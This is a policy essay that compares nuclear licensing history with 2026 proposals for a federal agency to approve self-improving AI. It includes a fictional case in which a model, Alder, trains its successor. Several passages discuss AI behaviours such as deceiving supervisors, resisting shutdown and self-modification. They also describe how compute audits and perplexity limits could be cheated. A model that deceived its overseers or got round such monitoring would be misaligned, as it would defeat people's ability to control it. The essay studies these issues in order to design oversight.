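The NRC has since been revising its rules very quickly. Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that in July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which may be its most important in a generation. The same month, it proposed replacing the rule that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The proposal would also let companies average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, ask for higher limits for the public.

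In September lawmakers questioned these changes in a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied the changes' combined effect on safety. They asked the NRC to justify each important change and to provide the formal objections its employees had filed.

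Nieh defends the NRC's autonomy. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that in June he told a conference that regulators had to license reactors faster because demand for power was rising so quickly. The industry's complaints in the 1990s suggest that the NRC can drop some requirements without making plants less safe. But a deadline applies equally to important and unimportant requirements.

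One of the new rules partly reconnects the two halves of the old Commission. The Department of Energy and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can authorize demonstration reactors. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to let companies use the results in applications for commercial licenses. The NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* calls this "direct leveraging" of the earlier authorizations.

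Test results from a working reactor are valuable evidence, and the old Commission's advisers wanted such results before the Fermi reactor. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their commercial plant differs from the demonstration, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). But the Department of Energy also promotes new reactors, so the NRC's independence will depend on how closely it checks both the department's data and the department's conclusions.

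The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had opposed the Commission over emergency cooling, thinks the NRC is already approving too much. It objected when the NRC allowed Long Mott Energy to build four small reactors beside a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. Its *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* calls the permit a sign of a "broken" agency. The reactors will lack the kind of containment building that held at Three Mile Island. Their designers rely instead on layers of coating around tiny fuel particles to keep the radioactivity in.

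The NRC is also narrowing the work of its reactor safeguards committee, whose reviews Congress required by law after the Fermi dispute. Under a rule the NRC announced on November 12, 2026, the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other important safety questions. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The experts would have more time for unfamiliar designs, where their predecessors were most useful in 1956. But someone now has to decide in advance which designs raise important questions, and could overlook a problem with an ordinary part, like the valve where the trouble at Three Mile Island began.

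Congress may also change the public hearings that it required in 1957. In September 2026 a House committee unanimously approved six bills on nuclear regulation, covering topics including mandatory hearings, independent technical review and NRC staffing. Finan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that such reforms will last only if the NRC becomes more efficient without losing safety oversight or public confidence. Most of the new rules are still proposals or have only just become final, so there is little evidence yet of how they affect safety.

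## Current proposals for federal approval of self-improving AI

Members of Congress proposed in 2026 that the federal government license AI, while the NRC was rewriting its rules to license reactors faster. None of their proposals had become law by early December, and developers still needed no federal permission to train a model. The proposals differ mainly in whether developers would need permission to train a model, to release it to the public, or to let it improve itself.

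### The first federal steps

The Trump administration began with an executive order, signed in the days before June 4, 2026, under which federal agencies would review new frontier models, the most capable ones, if developers agreed, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years. Courts have similarly held that states cannot set their own radiation standards for nuclear reactors. If Congress overrode state AI laws, weak federal reviews would matter more, because no state could make up for them.

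In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut their systems down. But they could start training without asking for approval, so officials would act only after learning of a danger.

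An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make evaluation by the Department of Energy mandatory for advanced AI systems. According to the text on congress.wiki, the department would have 90 days to set up the evaluation program. Developers would have to supply information, including how they trained a system. Those who did not comply would be barred from deploying the system in interstate or foreign commerce, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if they deployed it anyway.

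The Department of Energy is an awkward choice because under this bill it would evaluate other developers' AI systems while training its own in the Genesis Mission. It also inherited the Commission's laboratories and weapons work. Models it used only inside its laboratories might not count as deployed in commerce, in which case the department would regulate itself or go unregulated.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

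On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause work on other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules for resuming that work. Sanders's office had announced the plan earlier that month, presenting it as a way to hold companies to their own promises, such as Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would pause or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards.

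The sponsors appear to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. An outline by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions would also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The best models of late 2026 arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks, so the first wording might have banned products in daily use. Under the narrower wording, someone would still have to decide which tasks count.

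The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. A data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The 1946 Act also based control on size, exempting research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable systems. It would also apply regardless of who does the work, so a project run entirely by people would need the same permission as one run mostly by a model.

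The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A President who left its posts empty, or a Congress that underfunded it, could therefore prolong the pause without a vote to extend it. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). For self-improving AI, the period between those two steps matters most, because a developer might never release its best model and could use it privately to build the next one. The department could prevent this only if it had the power to reject development plans or if its rules treated internal use as deployment.

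Sanders and Casar also want the department to monitor frontier systems at every stage and to supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would give it independent advice. Their outline gives the department no duty to promote AI and no AI projects of its own. The outline bans superintelligence for any "person or entity" without specifying whether that includes federal agencies, so the bill would need to cover them explicitly to avoid repeating the Commission's exemption for its own work.

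Anyone who tried to violate the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the 1946 Act, the ordinary maximum sentence for making a bomb without permission was only five years.

The bill does not nationalize AI, but in June Sanders introduced another that would give the public a financial interest in it. That bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, a government investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If Congress passed both bills and the fund kept AI shares, the government would profit from companies whose projects its new department was restricting. The fund and the department would at least be separate bodies, whereas the Atomic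 Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The most common objection to strict limits is that China would continue while the United States stopped. President Trump, who regards AI as a race with China, told the United Nations the day before the bill appeared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not they were in place.

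After the November elections, a congresswoman called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one. Trump could veto it even if a friendlier Congress passed it.

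### Khanna's licensing agency

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has made the most direct comparison with nuclear regulation. On September 10 Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". He wanted the agency to certify that developers could contain a model before they released it, and that the model could not rewrite itself without human permission.

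Later that month Khanna gave CNBC a summary of a bill he planned to introduce, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan's *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. The same agency would license the training and deployment of models.

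Khanna's proposal comes closest to approval authority over self-improving AI. Sanders and Casar mainly use the size of a training project to decide what to regulate, while Khanna would regulate what the model does. His approach fits the danger better but is harder to apply. Officials can estimate in advance how many operations a project will need, but they would have to inspect a company's daily work to find out whether a model was improving its successor or just helping engineers write code.

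Khanna proposes putting independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to the agency. The NRC similarly keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, because a regulator that relies on a company's paperwork can miss what the staff do every day. The auditors would also need access to records of what the models did, and Khanna would make it a crime for employees to disable logging, containment systems or kill switches.

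The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Naming companies would make the law easy to apply at first, but Congress or the agency would have to update the list when a new developer caught up. The agency would also regulate the advanced chips these companies use, which would give it some of the leverage the Commission had over North Carolina State by controlling the fuel.

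Khanna would require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that Congress should first find out whether insurers will sell it. Private insurers would not fully cover the worst reactor accidents, and Congress filled part of the gap with the Price-Anderson Act. If insurers also refused to cover the largest AI risks, Khanna's requirement could prevent companies from releasing models or give Congress a reason to offer a similar subsidy. The requirement might also exclude models that companies use only internally, depending on how Congress wrote it.

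Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not on requests from AI executives. That reduces the risk that the companies will write their own rules. The Commission's early history suggests that independent experts would still be hard to find, because many of the people who understood reactors well enough to judge them worked for the Commission or the industry. Khanna's agency would have to hire some of its experts from the four companies it would regulate.

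### Sunstein's commission

On September 11, *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposed an agency whose leadership would look more like the old Commission's. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in President Obama's White House, wants the agency to have several members because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. He calls five "a good number". Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission five members for much the same reason.

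Sunstein calls his notes tentative and does not decide whether the agency should license anything. He is more definite that it should be able to investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, write rules and impose civil penalties, with courts able to review the rules and penalties. He also thinks it should be able to issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", and that courts should probably be able to review those too.

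He also suggests requiring a report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of the agency's creation, perhaps in classified and public versions. This would involve much less secrecy than the Restricted Data rule. But the agency would presumably choose what went into the public version, so it could still leave out facts that embarrassed it.

The commission might have to weigh costs and benefits when it wrote rules. This would not make it a promoter of AI, because it could find that a project's costs outweighed its benefits. But the benefits of a new model may be easier to count than a small chance of catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar difficulty with the Fermi reactor.

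AI companies might pay for the agency, though Sunstein is unsure. The NRC already collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Such fees protect an agency from budget cuts, but they also give it some reason to keep its licensees in business. That reason would be stronger if only four or five companies paid.

### Disclosure without permission

A lighter proposal would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models, but would let them continue without approval. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published this framework in October, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

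The 1946 Act gave the Commission a comparable power over research that needed no nuclear material, letting it ask for reports but not stop the work. For AI, reports would at least supply figures that Congress now lacks. Anthropic chose its own definition of "leading" when it announced that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development. If every developer had to report using the same definitions, officials could compare companies and see how quickly AI's share of the work was rising. Legislators could also use the figures to decide which projects should need a permit.

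Disclosure alone would not help much in an emergency, because officials might learn that a company had handed most of its research to a model but have no power to intervene. Combining disclosure with the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government both information and a way to act on it. Companies would still not have to show that a project was safe before starting it.

### The proposals compared

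In the table, "not mentioned" means the point does not appear in Sanders and Casar's outline or press accounts of their bill, in press accounts of Khanna's summary and the disclosure framework, or in Sunstein's essay.

| Question | Sanders-Casar | Khanna | Sunstein | Disclosure framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it own AI models or computers? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
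| Would it license training? | Charter to build advanced AI; plans submitted before development | Yes | Left open | No |
| Would it control information? | Not mentioned | Sets standards for isolating models; no secrecy rule mentioned | Can require reports; may classify part of its risk report | Companies disclose how they use AI in development |
| Would it promote AI? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
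| Would it run its own AI projects? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who would head it? | Cabinet-level head | Not mentioned | Five members, including a chair | No new agency mentioned |
| Who would review its decisions? | Not mentioned; an expert board advises | Not mentioned | Courts | Not mentioned |

None of the four proposals, as described so far, would revive the ownership monopoly or the dual mandate, so they resemble the NRC much more than the Atomic Energy Commission. But Congress can add duties later. A sentence directing the agency to help the country lead in AI would fit easily into any of these bills and would bring back much of the conflict that Congress removed from nuclear regulation in 1974.

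The gap in the last row of the table is probably the easiest to fill, because general administrative law usually lets people challenge a federal agency in court even when the agency's statute does not mention appeals. Independence from the President is much harder to write into law.

### The President's power to fire commissioners

For 90 years the legal basis for independent agencies was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal over policy. Congress gave similar protection to the atomic energy commissioners in 1946 and to the NRC's members in 1974.

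In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. She sued, and the Supreme Court heard the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in December 2025. The administration asked the Court to overrule the 1935 decision, arguing that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it.

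Sunstein wrote that by September 2026 the Court had "thrown the whole idea of independent agencies into the constitutional garbage heap". He lists the Federal Reserve Board as the only definite exception, though he thinks there may be others. In a May 2025 order, the Court distinguished the Federal Reserve from other agencies because of its unusual structure and its roots in the country's early national banks. An agency that licensed AI projects, investigated companies and fined them would have trouble claiming the same history.

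Sunstein considers it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can still create an independent AI commission. An agency modeled on the 1946 structure could still have five members, staggered terms and Senate confirmation. The restriction on firing members would probably be invalid, and without it the President could remove them before their five-year terms ended. Trump fired an NRC commissioner in 2025 despite such a restriction.

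The ruling matters less for the department Sanders and Casar propose, because Presidents have always been able to dismiss cabinet secretaries. It makes Sunstein's commission more like that department. Five commissioners would still bring more views to a decision than one secretary, and a dissenting member could publish an objection. But neither agency could be sure of prevailing in a serious disagreement with the White House.

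A President with the power to remove commissioners could fire cautious ones to speed up AI development or less cautious ones to stop it. Companies planning multibillion-dollar projects might therefore want secure tenure for commissioners as much as safety advocates do.

Sunstein suggests that the President could publicly promise to fire commissioners only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and it would not commit the next President. Congress could also make interference easier to see, for example by requiring the agency to publish its staff's technical findings before the commissioners voted. The President could still fire a commissioner who agreed with those findings, but the findings would already be public.

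### An invented application

Larkfield AI, a fictional company, wants its current model, Alder, to run most of the training of a successor called Birch. Alder would choose the training data, write the code, run experiments and adjust the process as it went. Ten employees would supervise it and could stop it at any time. The project would use 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the Sanders-Casar threshold, and take three months.

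Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Larkfield could do nothing until the new department had its staff and rules. Then it would need to get a charter and submit a development plan with the evidence the rules required. The most useful evidence would probably be tests of whether Alder deceives its supervisors, records of its earlier work on training, a forecast of Birch's abilities, and an explanation of how the employees would notice a problem in time to stop it.

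Some of this evidence could end the project, because the bill, according to Roll Call, bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for officials to watch for. If the ban applies, Larkfield would have a reason not to test Alder thoroughly for deception, so the department would need to run the tests itself or choose who runs them.

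Larkfield's lawyers could also argue that Alder was not modifying itself, because Birch would be a separate model with its own weights and Alder would be unchanged. This would be a poor reason to exempt the project, since the danger depends on what Birch can do and how much control people had over making it. Congress could prevent this argument by explicitly covering successor models in the law.

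The department's staff would review the plan. The expert advisory board could advise on AI in general, but the sponsors' outline does not give it a right to see each application. The Atomic Energy Commission's safeguards committee gained a stronger role in 1957, after the dispute over the Fermi reactor.

The reviewers would then have to judge whether Birch might turn out to be superintelligent, which nobody could know before training it. The Commission faced similar uncertainty when it issued construction permits for reactors with incomplete designs. But people can run and test a half-trained model, which they can't do with a half-built reactor. The department could require Larkfield to pause training at set points and let outside testers examine Birch before continuing. Letting Alder conduct those tests would be unwise.

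The head of the department would presumably make the decision. The sponsors' outline does not require the department to publish its reasons, and it does not describe an appeal. Larkfield could probably sue under general administrative law if the department refused its application. Suing would be harder for an opponent of the project, who would first have to find out that the application existed and then show a concrete injury of their own, as federal courts generally require.

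Khanna's agency would probably reach the main question sooner, because his bill would require a license for training even if Larkfield never released Birch, and would ban recursive self-improvement until the agency approved it. Auditors already working at the company could check how much of the project Alder would control. But Larkfield might still dispute whether one round of training a successor, with people watching, counts as recursive.

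How Sunstein's commission could handle the application depends heavily on whether Congress gave it licensing power. If it had none, Larkfield would file the required reports and start training. The commission could stop the project only by showing that it broke a rule or by issuing an emergency order. Alder's growing role in research might worry the commissioners a great deal without being an imminent threat.

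Suppose instead that Congress gave the commission licensing power. The commission would set rules on what evidence Larkfield had to provide, and it could use its investigative powers to get the rest. The staff would study the evidence, and the commission might have to consult the Secretary of Defense or State. The five members would then vote. Sunstein does not discuss whether they would have to publish individual decisions, but they would need to give reasons that could hold up in court.

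If the commission voted three to two against Larkfield, a President who wanted the project could fire one of the members who voted no and leave a tie, or fire two and leave a two-to-one majority in favor. The NRC needs only three members to make decisions. If the AI commission had the same rule, the President could get the license approved without asking the Senate to confirm anyone.

Larkfield or its opponents could challenge the final decision in court. The judges would ask whether the commission had followed the law, considered the evidence and explained its decision. They probably would not decide for themselves whether Birch was safe, just as the judges in the Calvert Cliffs case left the final weighing of a plant's benefits against its environmental harm to the Atomic Energy Commission.

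The courts might also act too late. The Fermi case took almost five years to get from the permit to the Supreme Court, and Larkfield would need only three months to train Birch. Unless a judge suspended the license, Larkfield could be using Birch to help train the next model before a court heard the appeal.

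## Does the record count against a single approver for AI?

Under both the Sanders-Casar bill and the Khanna bill, a single agency would decide whether Larkfield could train Birch. The Atomic Energy Commission's history offers an argument against that arrangement and an argument for it. The argument against has four premises:

1. The Commission controlled nuclear material, promoted nuclear power, judged its safety and kept much of the evidence secret.
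2. Combining these jobs led to bad safety decisions and made the Commission hard to hold to account.
3. A single approver for self-improving AI would combine the same jobs.
4. AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that made the combination harmful.

If all four are true, Congress should not let one agency approve self-improving AI. The argument in favor has three:

1. One agency kept the material for atomic bombs out of private hands.
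2. Self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need similar control.
3. One agency could exercise that control over AI.

### What caused the Commission's failures

The Commission did all four jobs for only part of its life, because it had no private power stations to license before 1954. Its troubles grew as Congress dismantled its ownership monopoly, when they should have eased if the monopoly had caused them. The Fermi dispute began two years after Congress let companies own reactors, and the dispute over emergency cooling came seven years after Congress let them own fuel. The 1974 breakup is therefore better evidence against the dual mandate than against the monopoly.

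This timing suggests that the dual mandate caused the mistakes, but the Commission had few civilian reactors to make mistakes about before 1954. The dual mandate also does not explain the harm from the Nevada tests, where the Commission judged its own work, or the harm in the private uranium mines, where it was only a customer.

None of these faults came from being the only agency that could grant a license. The argument against a single approver works only if an agency with the power to approve a technology also tends to promote it, regulate itself and keep secrets.

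One agency's history can't fully separate the causes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of them also warn that there is only one case to study and that nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. Britain is the nearest thing to a second case, because it separated inspection from the development of nuclear power 15 years before the United States did.

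### Britain's separate inspectorate

Britain's equivalent of the Commission was the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body that ran research sites and made material for bombs. On October 10, 1957, a fire broke out in one of its plutonium-producing reactors at Windscale, on England's northwest coast, and released a significant amount of radioactive material. The Authority's own chairman set up the inquiry, according to the abstract of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The investigators interviewed 37 people and reported to him 16 days after the fire. The public could not read their report until January 1988.

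According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, the Prime Minister asked Sir Alexander Fleck to recommend remedies for weaknesses in the Authority's organization and assured members that the accident had no bearing on the safety of the power stations then under construction. By July 1958 the Authority was strengthening its own safety branch, and the government was drafting a licensing law for everyone else (Hansard, 1958). Parliament passed the law in 1959, requiring them to get a license from a minister, who had inspectors to advise him, before building or running a reactor on land.

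NDA Archives' *1960s* attributes the new system to the fire. But Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years* notes that an independent inspectorate had already been proposed and the fire only hastened it. So Britain may have been heading for separation anyway.

The law exempted the Authority, so the new inspectors had no power over Windscale. Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, defended this in the House of Lords in November 1958. He said that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would need much closer daily contact with it than with an ordinary power station. He added that the government would need a larger inspectorate to avoid delays, and that the inspectors would have to know as much about advanced research as the Authority's own scientists (Hansard (1958)). Reginald Maudling made the same case in the Commons the following February, saying it was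 "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about the subject (Hansard (1959)).

The shortage of experts was real, but this reasoning would give the least outside scrutiny to the most dangerous and least familiar work. Ministers instead planned to direct the Authority to follow the inspectors' codes of practice as far as practicable. Britain took decades to bring this work under the inspectors. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* reports that they gained power over fuel processing around 1970, over the Authority's remaining sites in the 1990s, and over the atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield in 1997. The US weapons plants still have no outside licensing agency.

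Public bodies owned nearly all of Britain's reactors when the law passed. Lord Mills knew of only one in private industry, a research reactor. Britain still had separate inspection of its power stations, which is further evidence that government ownership need not prevent independent regulation.

The inspectors used their independence in the early 1970s, when they stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool, in northeast England, because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The changes took nearly 18 months and were very expensive for the state-owned utility. The utility worried that inspectors would keep demanding changes late in construction, which led to a new safety report that came before building started. At the Fermi reactor, by contrast, the Commission had let the company build first and answer the hardest questions later.

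Even so, the separation was incomplete. The inspectors worked for the Minister of Power, who was also responsible for the electricity supply, and the government expected them to rely heavily on the Authority's knowledge. Fleck chaired a committee of outside experts to advise the ministers on safety (Hansard (1960)). The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, dates only from 2014 (*Office for Nuclear Regulation Post Implementation Review 2022*).

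The British example supports separating inspection from development and inspecting the government's own sites. It gives little support for having two approvers, because Parliament relied on one inspectorate to judge reactor safety.

### Whether an AI agency would combine the same jobs

The current proposals, as their sponsors have described them, would not combine the Commission's jobs in an AI approver, but that could change.

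Some people already want the agency to encourage AI. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic praise the 1954 Act for opening nuclear technology to companies under a single federal regulator. They credit this approach with helping the United States lead safely in nuclear technology, and want a similar system for AI that "encourages the positive commercial development" behind American leadership. Clear federal rules could help companies invest without giving the regulator a duty to promote them, but making encouragement one of the agency's duties would bring back the dual mandate.

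Secrecy is more likely to return than ownership, and it might return without a new law. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster.

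That worry is reasonable, and a federal agency would hear it from every company it licensed. The agency would also have to consider what foreign governments could learn. It could then withhold the evidence behind an approval from the public, even if nobody meant to protect the agency from criticism.

### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

The arguments for and against a single approver rely on different similarities between AI and atomic energy. The argument against is mainly about how officials behave when they want a project to succeed and can't be sure it is safe, while the argument for depends on whether a government can control AI as it controlled plutonium.

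A bomb needs fissionable material, which was controllable because it came from a few enormous plants. The closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?* that digital technology still needs physical space and energy, and that US export controls on chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. According to Hatz, the case for controlling chips rests on the small number of firms in the supply chain, but its supporters acknowledge two limits. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it could with stolen plutonium.

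Better training methods also let developers do more with the same chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A law that applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations would have missed them. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated how many operations the models used.

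Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish discussed the implications for regulators the same day, saying that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. Anthropic had supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for a California law, but since June it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The Sanders-Casar threshold is also 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes his recommendation more credible.

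Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this kind of progress by training small models with the public methods and data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, to about 44, a result that took 10^26 operations with the methods of 2019 would take about 2.3 × 10^24 with those of 2025, well below either threshold. Their largest experiments used only 10^19 operations, so the factors may be quite different for frontier models. But any fixed limit becomes less effective as methods improve, and no agency can physically control a better way of choosing training data.

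*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller clusters might soon be enough. Another user replied that Kaplan had written about "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Large clusters may also remain necessary for finding better methods, since researchers run many experiments before the final training run. Controlling chips would probably still slow self-improving AI, but it would leave many more gaps than controlling plutonium did.

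An agency could try to limit a model's measured ability instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss does not reflect the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would help but that developers could cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit, but be just as useful for research.

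In 1946 the government already owned the atomic plants, and Congress only had to decide which part of the government should run them. Today's leading AI models, however, come from private companies. A government monopoly would mean taking these companies' property, which would lead to lawsuits and compensation. Licensing would let the companies keep their property, but the agency would start with far less knowledge than the companies it regulated.

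The best reason for combining development and regulation in the 1950s was that only the people who built reactors understood them. Lord Mills used this argument to exempt the Authority, and the Joint Committee's staff used a similar one against splitting the Commission. The argument is much weaker for AI, because most of the experts work for companies. Running its own development program would give an AI agency their knowledge only if it also hired them. Otherwise, the agency would still depend on the companies for information, as the old regulators depended on the reactor builders.

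AI development is harder to observe from outside than nuclear weapons development was. Nobody could hide Oak Ridge from its neighbors, and American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb from its debris. Inspectors can find a large data center, but they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI companies, and proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

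Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how auditors could check that division of computing power. Companies would record the purpose of each job on their chips and the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown depended on it, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the auditors' error to about 6 percent. At a company with 100,000 chips running constantly, that error could hide the work of 6,000. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for an important project, 6,000 might eventually be enough.

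An AI agency would have less time to correct a bad approval than the Commission had. The Commission approved the Fermi reactor too early, but the plant took seven years to go from permit to startup, so the Commission's advisers had time to run more experiments. A training run may last only a few months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that fully autonomous self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready. It also reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress because much of it may be routine.

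Fear of the Soviet Union made American officials want more bombs and faster reactor development, and fear of China now pushes them toward faster AI development. This similarity should probably worry an AI agency most, because it could make its officials reluctant to refuse a project even if they had no duty to promote AI. A second approver would feel the same pressure.

On the whole, the likenesses support the warning about officials' judgment, while the differences weaken the hope of controlling AI through its physical inputs.

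### Scholars on the nuclear analogy

Scholars usually compare AI with nuclear technology to answer questions about international control, and many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and inspect its use. The works on domestic safety that Hatz reviewed draw on the NRC and on regulators of aviation, medicines and finance. She finds these works fairly optimistic. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear job, such as auditing companies or responding to incidents.

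Critics of the analogy say that AI is a general-purpose technology, spreads as software, moves faster than institutions, and belongs mainly to private companies. They also say that no event has convinced the world of AI's dangers the way Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because even a policy that failed or would not transfer can teach something. Her argument is a good reason to study the Commission but a weaker reason to copy it, since she says that direct copying would require much closer similarities.

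Backovsky and Bryson defend the analogy more strongly. They say the IAEA is one of the most effective international organizations because it combines technical skill with political independence. They cite its director's 2003 statement to the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which contradicted the United States. The IAEA also promotes nuclear technology, which may be a counterexample to the claim that promotion always ruins safety work. But its inspectors mainly check whether countries are diverting material to weapons, so they avoid the Commission's problem of licensing reactors that their own agency hopes to see built.

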